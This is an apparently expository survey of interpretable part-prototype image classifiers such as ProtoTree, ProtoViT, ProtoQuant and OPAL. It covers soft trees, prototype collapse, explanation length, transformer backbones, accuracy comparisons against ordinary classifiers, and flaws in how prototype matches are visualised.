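*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) replaces ProtoPNet's long sum with ProtoTree, a binary tree with a prototype at each internal node. At each node, an image goes right if it contains a close match to the prototype and left if it doesn't. Each leaf holds a probability for every species.

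During training the routing is soft, meaning that every image goes both ways in proportions that depend on the distance d between the prototype and the nearest latent patch:

$$P(\text{right}) = e^{-d}, \qquad P(\text{left}) = 1 - e^{-d}$$

An exact match sends the whole image down the right branch, and a distance of 0.69 splits it evenly between the two branches. The share of the image that reaches a leaf is the product of the proportions along its path. The prediction is the average of the leaf distributions, weighted by these shares.

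In an invented tree with three nodes, the root has a prototype for a red chest, the node to its right has one for a black wing, and the node to its left has one for a blue-grey wing. If a photograph of a scarlet tanager has distances of 0.105, 0.223 and 1.204 from these prototypes, the proportions going right at the three nodes are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3.

| Leaf | Share of the image | Tanager | Cardinal | Nuthatch |
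|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red chest, black wing | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Red chest, no black wing | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| No red chest, blue-grey wing | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| No red chest, no blue-grey wing | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The tanager's probability is 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.07 × 1/3, or about 0.725. The cardinal gets 0.223 and the nuthatch 0.052.

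Gradient descent trains the backbone and the prototypes using cross-entropy alone. Nauta and colleagues update the leaf distributions separately, because including them in gradient descent gave worse results. For each training image, every leaf gets credit for the correct species in proportion to its contribution to that species' probability. In the example, the first leaf contributed 0.684 of the tanager's 0.725 probability, so it gets 94% of the credit.

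ProtoTree needs no cluster cost because training it to make clear decisions already pulls prototypes towards real patches. The proportion of an image routed right at a node approaches 1 only as the distance between the node's prototype and the nearest patch in the image approaches zero. On CUB, the prototypes ended up an average of 0.002 from the nearest training patch, and projecting them onto those patches once after training changed accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points.

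Pruning makes the tree much smaller. A tree of height 9 starts with 512 leaves and 511 prototypes, and after training most leaves either favour one species or give all species nearly equal probability. With 200 species, a uniform leaf gives each a probability of 0.005, and Nauta and colleagues remove any leaf whose highest probability is no more than 0.01. They also remove any node left with only one branch. In the three-node example, pruning would remove the last leaf and the blue-grey wing prototype, and the nuthatch leaf would move up to the root's left branch. The tanager's probability would fall slightly, to 0.702. On CUB, pruning removed about 60% of the prototypes and left 202, with almost no change in accuracy. For cars, a tree of height 11 shrank from 2,047 prototypes to 195.

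The soft tree still uses every leaf, which is too much to read, so Nauta and colleagues convert it into a hard tree that follows one path. They choose the path in one of two ways. The greedy method goes right at each node if the proportion going right exceeds 0.5. The other method picks the leaf that receives the largest share of the image. The two methods can disagree. If 0.55 of an image goes right at the root and then splits 0.55 to 0.45 between two leaves, the greedy method picks the larger of those leaves, which receives about 0.30 of the image. If a leaf on the left takes 0.9 of the remaining 0.45, it receives 0.405, so the other method picks that leaf instead.

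On CUB, picking the leaf with the largest share gave the same prediction as the soft tree for 99.9% of test images, and the greedy method did so for 98.7%. Their accuracies were 82.19% and 82.07%, compared with 82.20% for the soft tree. A path contained 8.3 prototypes on average and never more than nine.

These short paths often depend on the absence of features. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a tree could classify a bird as a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, although many other species lack them too. Some nodes also test for background. One of Nauta and colleagues' trees uses a green leaf to separate a grey catbird from a black tern, because the training photographs usually show terns against sky or water. Prototypes near the root tend to be harder to interpret, probably because a single patch there has to divide a large, mixed group of species. Even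 so, people could follow the tree structure in earlier experiments that Davoodi and colleagues cite.

ProtoTree learns its own grouping of the species, whereas the hierarchical prototypes of Hase and colleagues (2019) follow a taxonomy that people supply, with separate prototypes at each level. Their network can therefore explain its classification of an image as an animal, then a primate, then a chimpanzee. It can also give an unfamiliar class only a general label, for example by classifying a handgun as a weapon when the only weapons in its training data were rifles. The explanations use familiar categories, but someone has to provide the taxonomy, which may not group classes by appearance.

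In ViT-NeT (2022), Kim, Nam and Ko put a prototype tree on a vision transformer, a backbone in which each patch's representation can include information from every other patch. The tree remains readable, but the patch that matches a node's prototype may contain information from elsewhere in the picture.

### What smaller sets cost in accuracy

Rymarczyk and colleagues collected the following results for single networks. The ResNet-50 backbones for birds were pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and the other backbones were pretrained on ImageNet.

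| Network | Backbone | Bird prototypes | CUB accuracy | Car prototypes | Stanford Cars accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 1,655 | 79.5% | 1,960 | 86.1% |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet-34 | 400 | 74.7% | 480 | 86.4% |
| TesNet | ResNet-34 | 2,000 | 82.7% | 1,960 | 92.6% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | 202 | 80.3% | 195 | 89.3% |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 202 | 82.2% | 195 | 86.6% |
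| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 | 202 | 85.5% | 195 | 88.9% |

The number of prototypes can apparently be cut tenfold without lowering accuracy. But the table doesn't show that a tree is more accurate than ProtoPNet's sum, because ProtoTree had a larger backbone with more relevant pretraining. On cars, where both backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, ProtoTree led by only half a point. With ResNet-34, TesNet was the most accurate on both datasets, so the longest lists of prototypes still had some advantage.

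### Prototype collapse

Redundancy also occurs within a class. In prototype collapse, several prototypes of the same class settle on the same region, so an explanation might show a wing three times without showing the head. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, measure this with a distinctiveness score. They draw a fixed-size box around each prototype's best match, calculate the overlap between the correct class's boxes as a fraction of their combined area, and subtract the average overlap from 100%. With five prototypes per species and a transformer backbone, ProtoPNet scored 12%, TesNet 82% and ProtoPool 90%.

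ProtoPNet's very low score may be partly due to the backbone, which is unlike those it was designed for, and many of its matches fell outside the bird. Prototypes scattered over the background would get a high score too, so Zhu and colleagues also measure how much of the object the prototypes cover together.

ProtoPNet's loss does little to prevent collapse, because no term separates prototypes of the same class. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that cross-entropy causes it through neural collapse, the tendency late in training for the features of all images in a class to converge on a single average vector. Prototypes that follow those features end up pointing in the same direction. If every latent patch did become identical, a prototype would match all regions of an image equally well instead of just one, so the argument is better read as describing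 a pressure towards collapse than a state that networks reach.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports this weaker reading. They fixed the prototypes and trained only parts of the backbone. Before this training, distinctiveness was 96% and accuracy 78%. Training for classification alone raised accuracy to 91% but lowered distinctiveness to 80%. When they added a loss that pulled each patch toward its own prototype and away from the other prototypes of its class, accuracy stayed at 91% and distinctiveness returned to 97%. Because the prototypes were fixed, the change must have come from the features.

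Their method is "non-parametric" in the sense that it doesn't learn prototypes by gradient descent. It takes features from a backbone pretrained without labels, discards background patches and sorts each class's remaining patches into clusters of about equal size. Each prototype is a running average of its cluster. Without the constraints on cluster assignment, accuracy fell to 9%. Requiring equal sizes is somewhat artificial, since a wing covers many more patches than a beak. With five prototypes per species, the full method scored about 94% for distinctiveness and 91% for accuracy on CUB.

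Jia and colleagues make complete collapse impossible by keeping the prototypes of each class exactly orthogonal throughout training, whereas TesNet encourages orthogonality with a penalty that other terms can outweigh. All such orthogonal arrangements form a curved space, the Stiefel manifold, and a correction after each training step returns the prototypes to it. Each prototype also has a strength, which a penalty can reduce to exactly zero, so the number of active prototypes may differ between classes.

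Orthogonality still leaves the individual prototypes undetermined. Suppose a patch has components of 3 and 4 along two equally weighted prototypes. The class score uses the sum of their squares, 9 + 16 = 25. If both prototypes rotate by 45 degrees, the components become about 4.95 and 0.71, and the sum is 24.5 + 0.5, which is again 25. The prediction is unchanged, but an explanation that showed two substantial contributions now shows almost only one. Jia and colleagues therefore add terms that favour compact regions with little overlap. They report higher accuracy than earlier interpretable networks.

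*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes before training. Each class has its own small group of output channels, and each channel is one prototype. At every cell, a softmax makes all the channels compete. The network takes each channel's highest value, scales the resulting vector to length 1 and compares it with a fixed target in which the correct class's channels are equal and all others are zero. With three prototypes per class, a vector that uses only one of them has a cosine similarity of 0.58 to the target, while one that uses all three equally has a similarity of 1. Training therefore rewards the network for using all of a class's prototypes. It needs only one stage and no extra loss terms.

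This competition encourages parts to stay separate but does not guarantee it. Three channels that each score 1/3 in the same cell give the same scaled vector as three that each score 1 in different cells. Separate cells do have an advantage in practice, because higher peaks stand out better against stray values in other channels. Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL was more accurate than the corresponding ordinary networks on five datasets. Like PIP-Net, OPAL gives up projection, so its prototypes have no source photograph.

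### How many prototypes one decision needs

The total number of prototypes matters less to a user who sees only the ten best matches, provided that those ten account for the decision. Davoodi and colleagues tested this on CUB by keeping only an image's highest-scoring prototypes and checking whether the network still chose the same class, whether or not that class was correct. ProtoPNet needed relatively few prototypes to do so. ProtoPool kept only 12% of its decisions with ten prototypes, and 39% with 100 of its 202.

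Sharing probably explains much of the difference. In ProtoPNet, each strong match counts mainly for one species, so a few can decide the result. A strong match in ProtoPool may support ten species, so the decision depends on many weaker matches that tell them apart. ProtoPool's top ten was therefore less informative than ProtoPNet's, even though its full list was shorter.

Deletion tests only whether the prediction holds when all the hidden scores are zero. An abductive latent explanation meets a stricter standard. It is a set of facts about an image's latent patches and their similarity to prototypes that logically guarantees the prediction, whatever the remaining values are. Soria and colleagues were counting the scores in such explanations when they reported 239 for an average ProtoPNet prediction.

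The simplest version adds scores to the explanation from highest to lowest. Suppose species A has two prototypes with scores of 6 and 3, species B has two with scores of 2 and 1, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. The 6 alone is not enough to guarantee the prediction, because each hidden score could be as high as 6, which would give B up to 12. Once the 3 is also known, A has 9 and B can have at most 3 + 3 = 6, so the prediction is certain. If B had ten prototypes, its hidden scores could still add up to 30, and the list would have to continue until its lowest score was small enough to rule B out. This is why networks with many prototypes per class can need long explanations.

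*Beyond L2* extends the method to other architectures. On CUB, guaranteeing a prediction took an average of 314 scores for ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net's standard deviation was 38, so a minority of images must have needed far more than 18. PIP-Net lost its advantage over ProtoPNet on photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, where it averaged 131 scores and ProtoPNet averaged 99.

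A guaranteed prediction survives deletion, because deletion sets the hidden scores to zero, which is one of the values they may take. An average of 67 for ProtoPool would therefore suggest that most decisions survive with 100 prototypes, which is hard to reconcile with Davoodi and colleagues' 39%. The two teams trained different networks, and the number of prototypes a decision needs may vary considerably with training as well as architecture.

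Other versions use the geometry of the latent space to narrow down the hidden scores. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and a second prototype is at distance 5 from the first, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second. ProtoPNet's formula then limits the second similarity score to between 0.03 and 0.06, so the explanation doesn't have to list it. But these explanations need facts about every patch. For ProtoPNet on CUB, the more compact of two such methods required an average of 1,349 patch-prototype pairs and about 41 minutes of computation per image.

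ProtoTree avoids this difficulty when it follows the greedy path. The left or right turns at no more than nine nodes determine the leaf, so prototypes elsewhere in the tree have no effect on it. A user who sees the whole path has a complete account of the decision from the similarity scores onwards, although some steps show only that the network found no good match.

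## Transformer backbones and the accuracy gap

The first part-prototype networks used convolutional backbones, whose layers combine each cell with its neighbours. Many newer ones use vision transformers, which tend to classify more accurately, but their vectors correspond less closely to specific places in the photograph.

### Tokens and attention

A vision transformer divides an image into squares, typically 16 pixels wide, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 squares. It converts each square into a vector, called a token, and adds numbers that encode the square's position. It also adds a class token, which gathers information about the whole image for the final classification. A part-prototype network can compare its prototypes with the 196 image tokens from the last layer, much as ProtoPNet compares its own with 49 grid cells.

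Before that, the tokens pass through a stack of attention layers. In simplified form, each layer updates token i by

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \sum_j a_{ij} W z_j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1$$

Here W is a learned matrix, and the layer computes the weights a_ij from the tokens. The distance between two patches does not limit these weights. If a patch of sky has a weight of 0.3 on the bird's head, its token carries information about the head after a single layer, and later layers mix the tokens again. A prototype that matches the sky token may be responding to the head, even though the display highlights the sky.

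Deep convolutional networks have a similar problem. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) points out that the region of pixels that can influence one cell grows with every layer and often ends up covering the whole image. Attention also doesn't erase location completely. *ProtoPFormer* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier measurements in which image tokens stayed strongly similar to their own positions in the input, although the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

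Xue and colleagues tested what happens when a transformer simply replaces the convolutional backbone in ProtoPNet. High similarity scores scattered across the image and often fell on the background. In one photograph of a red-winged blackbird, two prototypes matched the scenery behind it. Accuracy on CUB hardly suffered, however. With DeiT-Small, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, ProtoPNet reached 84.0% on uncropped photographs and an ordinary classifier 84.3%. With the smaller DeiT-Tiny, ProtoPNet was slightly ahead, at 81.4% to 80.6%. (ProtoTree fared much worse, with 70.6% on DeiT-Small.)

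Those background matches have two possible explanations, which look the same on an activation map. The network may have learned a confound, which is how Xue and colleagues interpret prototypes that matched grass in photographs of dogs, or the background tokens may have picked up information about the animal through attention.

### ProtoPFormer's global and local prototypes

ProtoPFormer tries to keep the matches on the object. Each class has global prototypes, which represent the whole bird, and local prototypes, which represent its parts. The network compares the global prototypes with the class token and the local prototypes with image tokens. Each set produces class scores, and the network adds them in a weighted sum with fixed weights. In one example, the global prototypes gave boat-tailed grackle a slightly higher score than the correct class, indigo bunting, but the local matches on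 the head, belly and feet reversed the result.

The network also uses the class token to find the foreground. It multiplies the attention weights from layer to layer to estimate how much each image token has influenced the class token. For birds, ProtoPFormer keeps the 81 most influential of the 196 tokens and removes the others from the last layer and the prototype comparison. This stops prototypes from matching the discarded tokens, but the remaining tokens can still contain information about the background because all the earlier layers have already mixed the tokens.

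A further loss term treats the activation map of each local prototype as a blob with a centre and a spread, and penalises blobs that are too wide or too close to another blob of the same class. With DeiT-Small, the full model reached 84.9% accuracy on CUB, 0.6 points above the ordinary classifier. The global prototypes contribute to this accuracy, which fell to 83.4% with three of them per class instead of ten.

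ProtoPFormer omits projection, partly because projection lowered accuracy with transformers. Xue and colleagues also argue that their prototypes are abstractions from the whole training set and need not equal any one patch. Ma and colleagues object that the nearest real patch may then lie arbitrarily far from the prototype, so showing that patch does not explain what the network compared. Their objection is strongest for the global prototypes, since the class token has no position to highlight.

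### ProtoViT's flexible prototypes

Ma and colleagues keep projection in their own model, ProtoViT. Each prototype consists of up to four sub-prototypes, and each sub-prototype is a vector that matches one token. The four can sit in different arrangements in different photographs, so a prototype for a tail can follow the tail when the bird turns. The score is a sum of cosine similarities, each of which lies between −1 and 1:

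$$s_j = \frac{4}{\sum_k u_{jk}} \sum_{k=1}^{4} u_{jk} \cos\big(z_{m(k)}, p_{jk}\big)$$

Here p_jk is the k-th sub-prototype of prototype j, z_m(k) is the token matched to it, and u_jk is 1 if the network has kept that sub-prototype and 0 if it has dropped it. The factor in front puts prototypes of different sizes on the same scale. If three sub-prototypes remain, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the factor scales their sum from 2.4 to 3.2 out of a possible 4.

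ProtoViT matches sub-prototypes to tokens greedily. It takes the most similar pair, removes both, and looks for the next pair among the tokens adjacent to the last match. This is fast but does not always find the highest total similarity. Suppose sub-prototype A has a similarity of 0.90 with one token and 0.80 with its neighbour, while B has 0.85 and 0.10 with the same two. Greedy matching gives the first token to A and the second to B, for a total of 1.00, while the opposite assignment would total 1.65.

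Another loss term penalises the least similar pair of sub-prototypes within a prototype, and a pruning stage can then drop sub-prototypes that don't fit. This should suit a uniform feature such as a blue tail better than a head, where an eye and a beak look different.

ProtoViT subtracts the class token from every image token before matching. Ma and colleagues borrowed the idea from ProtoPool's focal similarity, and accuracy drops substantially without it. The subtraction also makes every token depend explicitly on the whole image. A sub-prototype copied from a training photograph therefore contains a summary of the whole photograph as well as the small square displayed.

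Ma and colleagues checked locations with a benchmark that makes small adversarial changes to an image and measures how far the highlighted region moves. The location changed by 21.7% for ProtoViT, 24.0% for a convolutional ProtoPNet and 16.0% for TesNet, so on this measure the transformer did better than one convolutional network and worse than another. Projection also has limits. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes a ProtoViT that classifies birds with 85% accuracy using prototypes from photographs of cars.

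### Learning prototypes on a frozen backbone

ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT train the backbone along with the prototypes. A newer group of models freezes the backbone. Some of these use a foundation model, a network trained on a very large collection of data to serve many tasks. The usual choice is DINOv2, which is self-supervised, meaning it learned from unlabeled photographs. Freezing the backbone saves computation and prevents the classification loss from altering the features. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, such alterations made prototypes overlap. However, with a frozen backbone, prototypes can only express distinctions already present in the features.

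*Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProtoFM, which trains about 1.3 million parameters on top of a frozen DINOv2. A small network maps DINOv2's tokens into a new latent space, where ProtoFM compares them with its prototypes. Like PIP-Net, ProtoFM learns to assign a patch to the same prototype in two altered versions of an image. An alignment loss also encourages it to give similar assignments to patches that DINOv2 represents similarly. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds with exactly known parts, removing this loss cut prototype consistency from 0.65 to 0.37 but barely changed accuracy, so the frozen features evidently help prototypes stay on one part.

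On CUB, ProtoFM used 74 prototypes overall and about six for each prediction. ProtoViT has no comparable mechanism for keeping explanations short, and on FunnyBirds an average of 504 of its prototypes had nonzero importance. ProtoFM does not use projection, which ties each prototype to one training patch. Turbé and colleagues argue that projection fits neither the exemplar theory nor the prototype theory of human categories. They follow exemplar theory and represent each concept by the several patches nearest to its prototype.

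*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) freezes the backbone of a trained classifier and replaces its final layer. It first learns a codebook, a list of vectors that summarises the backbone's features, without class labels. Training assigns each latent patch to the codebook vector with the highest cosine similarity and pulls that vector towards the patch. A new final layer then learns non-negative weights from codebook vectors to classes.

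At each cell, the vectors compete through a sharp softmax, like ProtoPool's at a low temperature. This makes small changes to a photograph less likely to change a clear winner. Janusz and colleagues describe their prototypes as grounded in the training data, but this grounding is looser than projection because a codebook vector settles near the average of the patches assigned to it and need not equal any of them.

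Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, go further and force everything the classifier receives through a discrete description. DisParQ has a dictionary of 1,024 part concepts, such as a wheel, and selects at most 16 for each image. Every location belongs to exactly one of them. Since wheels differ, each selected concept also gets a code for its appearance, and removing these codes costs 12.2 points of accuracy. Much of the useful detail therefore lies in how a part looks rather than in which part it is. (In a user study, people matched DisParQ's concepts to the right region more often than those of two rival methods.)

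A small transformer then takes the description as input and predicts DINOv2's vector for the whole image, which an ordinary linear classifier uses. The effect of one concept can now depend on the others, so the model loses the simple sum that made ProtoPNet's last step readable. To explain a prediction, Pardyl and colleagues delete a concept, run the transformer again and measure how far the class score falls. The four largest falls made up between 56% and 100% of the total. These deletions do test the model, but the falls do not add up to the class score as ProtoPNet's contributions do.

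### Extracting prototypes from a finished classifier

Other methods leave the classifier's predictions alone and extract prototypes from it afterwards. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, rotate the axes of the classifier's final feature space so that each new axis, or channel, responds to one visual concept as far as possible. If Φ is the feature vector, W the matrix of class weights and U the rotation, then

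$$(W U^{\top})(U \Phi) = W \Phi$$

because UᵀU is the identity. The class scores, and therefore the accuracy, stay exactly the same.

ProDG chooses the rotation that maximises purity, which is the value of the strongest channel at a location divided by the length of the whole vector there. A vector of (5, 12) has length 13, so the second channel has a purity of 12/13, or 0.92. With class weights of 2 and 1, the two channels contribute 10 and 12 points. Rotating an axis to point along the vector changes the values to (13, 0) and raises the purity to 1, and a single channel then contributes all 22 points. ProDG then uses the image generator FLUX to create pictures that activate each channel with high purity. This does not require the training photographs, which is useful where privacy rules forbid access to them. Borycki and colleagues' earlier method, EPIC, instead searches a dataset for suitable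 patches.

Identical predictions do not make the explanation faithful. In the example, one set of axes describes the 22 points as two pieces of evidence, and the other describes the same points as a single piece. Neither account can be preferred on the basis of the classifier's output, and ProDG picks the one that produces purer channels. When ranking channels, ProDG also sets negative average activations to zero, although the classifier uses them, so the displayed contributions may not add up to the class score.

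The classifier never compares the photograph with the prototypes, so removing one would not change its decision. Chen and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 to prototypes found by searching for whatever activates a trained network most strongly. In ProDG, the pictures also reflect what FLUX tends to draw. A generated tortoise shell shows something that activates the channel, but it is not evidence that the classifier learned the channel from tortoise shells.

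Some related methods lose accuracy because they change the classifier. InfoDisent, for example, separates the features of a frozen backbone into more distinct channels. In Janusz and colleagues' comparison, it reached 67.8% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, 13 percentage points below the ordinary network.

### The original accuracy gap

Chen and colleagues trained six ProtoPNets on cropped bird photographs and compared each with an ordinary classifier that had the same backbone and training images:

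| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary classifier | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet outperformed only the weakest ordinary classifiers and was two to three and a half percentage points less accurate than the three strongest. This result loosely supports the claim of comparable accuracy, but not the stronger claim that interpretability did not reduce accuracy.

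Cropping photographs to the bird's bounding box, which ordinary photographs don't come with, raised the accuracy of single ProtoPNets by 4.4 to 5.8 percentage points. With VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 backbones, they reached 78.0%, 80.2% and 80.1% on cropped photographs, compared with 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% on full ones.

Chen and colleagues also ensembled ProtoPNets by adding their class scores. Three networks together reached 84.8% on cropped photographs, and a different three reached 80.8% on full ones. Each ensemble was about five points better than its best member. Its output is still a sum of similarity scores, but it draws on 6,000 prototypes instead of 2,000. Several of the published models that Chen and colleagues list alongside these ensembles are single networks, which might also have improved with ensembling. The best of the published models reached 86.5% on full photographs,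 well above the ProtoPNet ensemble.

### Cropping and tuning in later comparisons

The evidence for ProtoViT's reported lead over ordinary classifiers has a similar weakness. Ma and colleagues trained ProtoViT on cropped birds but took their baselines from the ProtoPFormer experiments, which used full photographs. With DeiT-Small, ProtoViT reached 85.4% accuracy and the baseline 84.3%. Cropping raised the accuracy of the original ProtoPNets by several times that difference, so this comparison cannot show that prototypes improve accuracy.

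Tuning can matter even more. Carretero and colleagues trained OPAL and its ordinary counterparts with the same settings. With ResNet-50, OPAL reached 80.8% on CUB, 8.2 points above a baseline of 72.6%. But Janusz and colleagues list 84.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50, which would put OPAL 3.7 points behind. On Stanford Cars, the two papers' ResNet-50 baselines are 71.9% and 89.0%, respectively. Comparing models under identical settings can be unfair, because settings that suit one model may lower another's accuracy.

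Poor tuning can also lower the prototype model's accuracy. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, built a framework called ProtoPNeXt for testing the components of these networks separately. They replaced the original ProtoPNet's distance with a similarity based on angles and tuned its settings with a search that used the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. With these two changes alone, ProtoPNet beat the accuracy of every earlier part-prototype model on CUB with several backbones. Some gains that papers credited to new architectures may therefore have come from better settings. When Willard and colleagues also tuned for prototype quality, accuracy changed by between +1.3 and −1.5 points, so better explanations did not require a large loss of accuracy.

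### How much of the gap remains

The table below lists results from 2025 and 2026. Each cell gives the prototype model's accuracy followed by that of an ordinary classifier on the same backbone, both in per cent.

| Model | Backbone | CUB | Stanford Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoFM (2025) | DINOv2, base size | 86.3 / 89.6 | 92.4 / 88.2 | – |
| ProtoQuant (2026) | ResNet-50 | 82.5 / 84.5 | 88.2 / 89.0 | 77.9 / 80.9 |
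| ProtoQuant (2026) | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6 / 88.4 | 92.6 / 92.4 | – |
| ProtoQuant (2026) | DeiT-Small | 86.9 / 86.9 | 91.0 / 89.9 | – |
| ProtoQuant (2026) | ConvNeXt-Large | – | – | 82.9 / 84.1 |
| ProtoQuant (2026) | ViT-B/16 | – | – | 80.1 / 80.7 |
| OPAL (2026) | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6 / 84.2 | 90.3 / 87.8 | – |
| DisParQ (2026) | DINOv2, base size | 89.4 / 90.4 | 91.0 / 93.2 | 83.2 / 83.4 |

The largest apparent gains again depend on the baseline. ProtoFM leads by 4.2 points on cars against a baseline of 88.2%, which Turbé and colleagues took from the original DINOv2 publication. Pardyl and colleagues measured 93.2% for a linear classifier on the same size of DINOv2, and ProtoFM trails that result by 0.8 points. OPAL falls behind on both birds and cars if the ConvNeXt-Tiny baselines from the ProtoQuant comparison replace its own. Even the stronger DINOv2 baselines are linear classifiers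 on frozen features, so training the whole backbone might give higher accuracy.

With a strong backbone, the best prototype models nearly match an ordinary classifier, coming within about a point on CUB and 0.2 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet result is more striking because the dataset's thousand classes cover all sorts of objects, and earlier part-prototype networks rarely performed well on it. Some models still trail by two to three points, including ProtoQuant with ResNet-50 on CUB and ImageNet, ProtoFM on birds and DisParQ on cars. Turbé and colleagues found a similar gap on chest X-rays. Their pneumonia detector scored 86.1 on AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, while a linear classifier on the same backbone scored 88.4.

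The gap also widens when explanations have to be short. In a test on CUB with ConvNeXt-Tiny, ProtoQuant reached 87.8% accuracy with its full codebook. Keeping only the ten strongest prototypes for each species cut this to 67.2%. Further training raised it to 86.1%, 2.3 points below the ordinary classifier. The information that separates species is apparently spread over many prototypes in a frozen latent space, and concentrating it in a few takes extra training.

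Most of the rise in accuracy since 2019 seems to come from the backbone and its training. The best single ProtoPNet on full bird photographs scored 75.7% in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The same design scored 84.0%, a gain of 8.3 points, when Xue and colleagues gave it DeiT-Small and a newer training procedure. ProtoPFormer's global prototypes, foreground mask and extra loss added only another 0.8 points.

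## Showing where a prototype matches an image

ProtoPNet computes a similarity score for each prototype and the grid cell where the prototype matches best. Users instead see a photograph with a coloured region and a box around it. Separate software draws this picture and does not affect the prediction, so training never corrects it. The picture can therefore be wrong even when the score and grid cell are correct.

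### From 49 scores to a box

The software enlarges ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 activation map to 224 by 224 pixels by interpolating smoothly between its 49 values. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the pixels with values above the 95th percentile. The software uses the same procedure on a prototype's source photograph to produce the picture of the prototype.

The photograph has 50,176 pixels, so the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels. One cell covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. The highlighted area is therefore always about the size of two and a half cells, whether the prototype matches a single cell or half the photograph. If two distant cells have nearly the same score, the 5% may be split between them, and the rectangle stretches over everything in between. ProtoTree avoids this stretching by setting every cell except the best match to zero before enlarging the grid.

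Interpolation also makes the map look more precise than it is. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the smooth colours lead non-experts to believe the network has estimated a value for every pixel.

### The receptive field of a cell

The box understates how much of the image can affect a match. Each cell's vector has a receptive field, the set of pixels that can affect it, that is much larger than the cell's own square of 32 by 32 pixels. A layer that combines each cell with its immediate neighbours widens the receptive field by twice the distance between neighbours. This adds only a few pixels in the early layers, but 64 in the last stage of ResNet-50, where neighbours are 32 pixels apart. *This actually looks like that* (2024) gives ResNet-50's full receptive field as 427 by 427 pixels, nearly twice the width of the photograph.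 A cell near the middle can therefore respond to any pixel in the picture, while a 50-pixel box marks only about 5% of them.

Carmichael and colleagues calculated that the average receptive field covers 100% of the image in most of the backbones that earlier part-prototype networks used. The smallest average, for VGG-19, was about 70%. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

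A cell's vector doesn't have to depend on the pixels at its own position. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Keep the Faith* with a small network whose two layers each copy the value of the upper-left neighbour. The second layer also keeps only every other position. If the input is a 3 by 3 image whose only bright pixel is in the top left corner, the first layer moves the bright value to the centre, and the second moves it to the bottom right of a 2 by 2 grid. Enlarging this grid highlights the bottom right of the image, although the only pixel that mattered is in the top left.

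That network is artificial, and trained networks may rely on much less than their full receptive field. Xu-Darme and colleagues ranked the pixels of each prototype's source photograph by importance and blackened the most important ones first. For a ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, blackening less than 2% of the pixels removed 80% of the similarity score on average. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19, the same drop required blackening about 7%. But ProtoPNet's score is very sensitive in this test, because a prototype matches its own source patch exactly, for a score of about 9.2, and loses 80% of that once the squared distance reaches 0.19. The experiment shows that blackening a few pixels can sharply lower the score, but the other pixels may still have contributed to the match.

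A misleading box can have two causes. The match may depend on the bird's head while the software draws the box around a twig. A better drawing method fixes this. Or the match may depend on pixels all over the photograph, in which case no small box could be right. A better drawing method can reveal this dependence, but removing it requires changing the network or its training.

### Altering pixels outside the box

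In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test whether the box contains everything the match depends on. For each CUB test photograph, they take the prototype with the highest score and draw its box, here enclosing the top 10% of pixels. They then use 40 small optimisation steps to change the pixels outside the box and lower the prototype's score as far as possible, while keeping the pixels inside the same. If the match depended only on the pixels inside, the score would not change.

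Three metrics describe what happens:

$$\mathrm{PLC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|b \cap b'|}{|b \cup b'|}\right], \qquad \mathrm{PAC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{g - g'}{g}\right], \qquad \mathrm{PRC} = \mathbb{E}\,[r' - r]$$

Primed symbols refer to the altered photograph, and 𝔼 is the average over all photographs. Location change (PLC) compares the boxes b and b′ by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. Activation change (PAC) is the fraction by which the prototype's highest similarity score g falls. Rank change (PRC) uses r, the number of prototypes from other classes that score higher than the chosen one.

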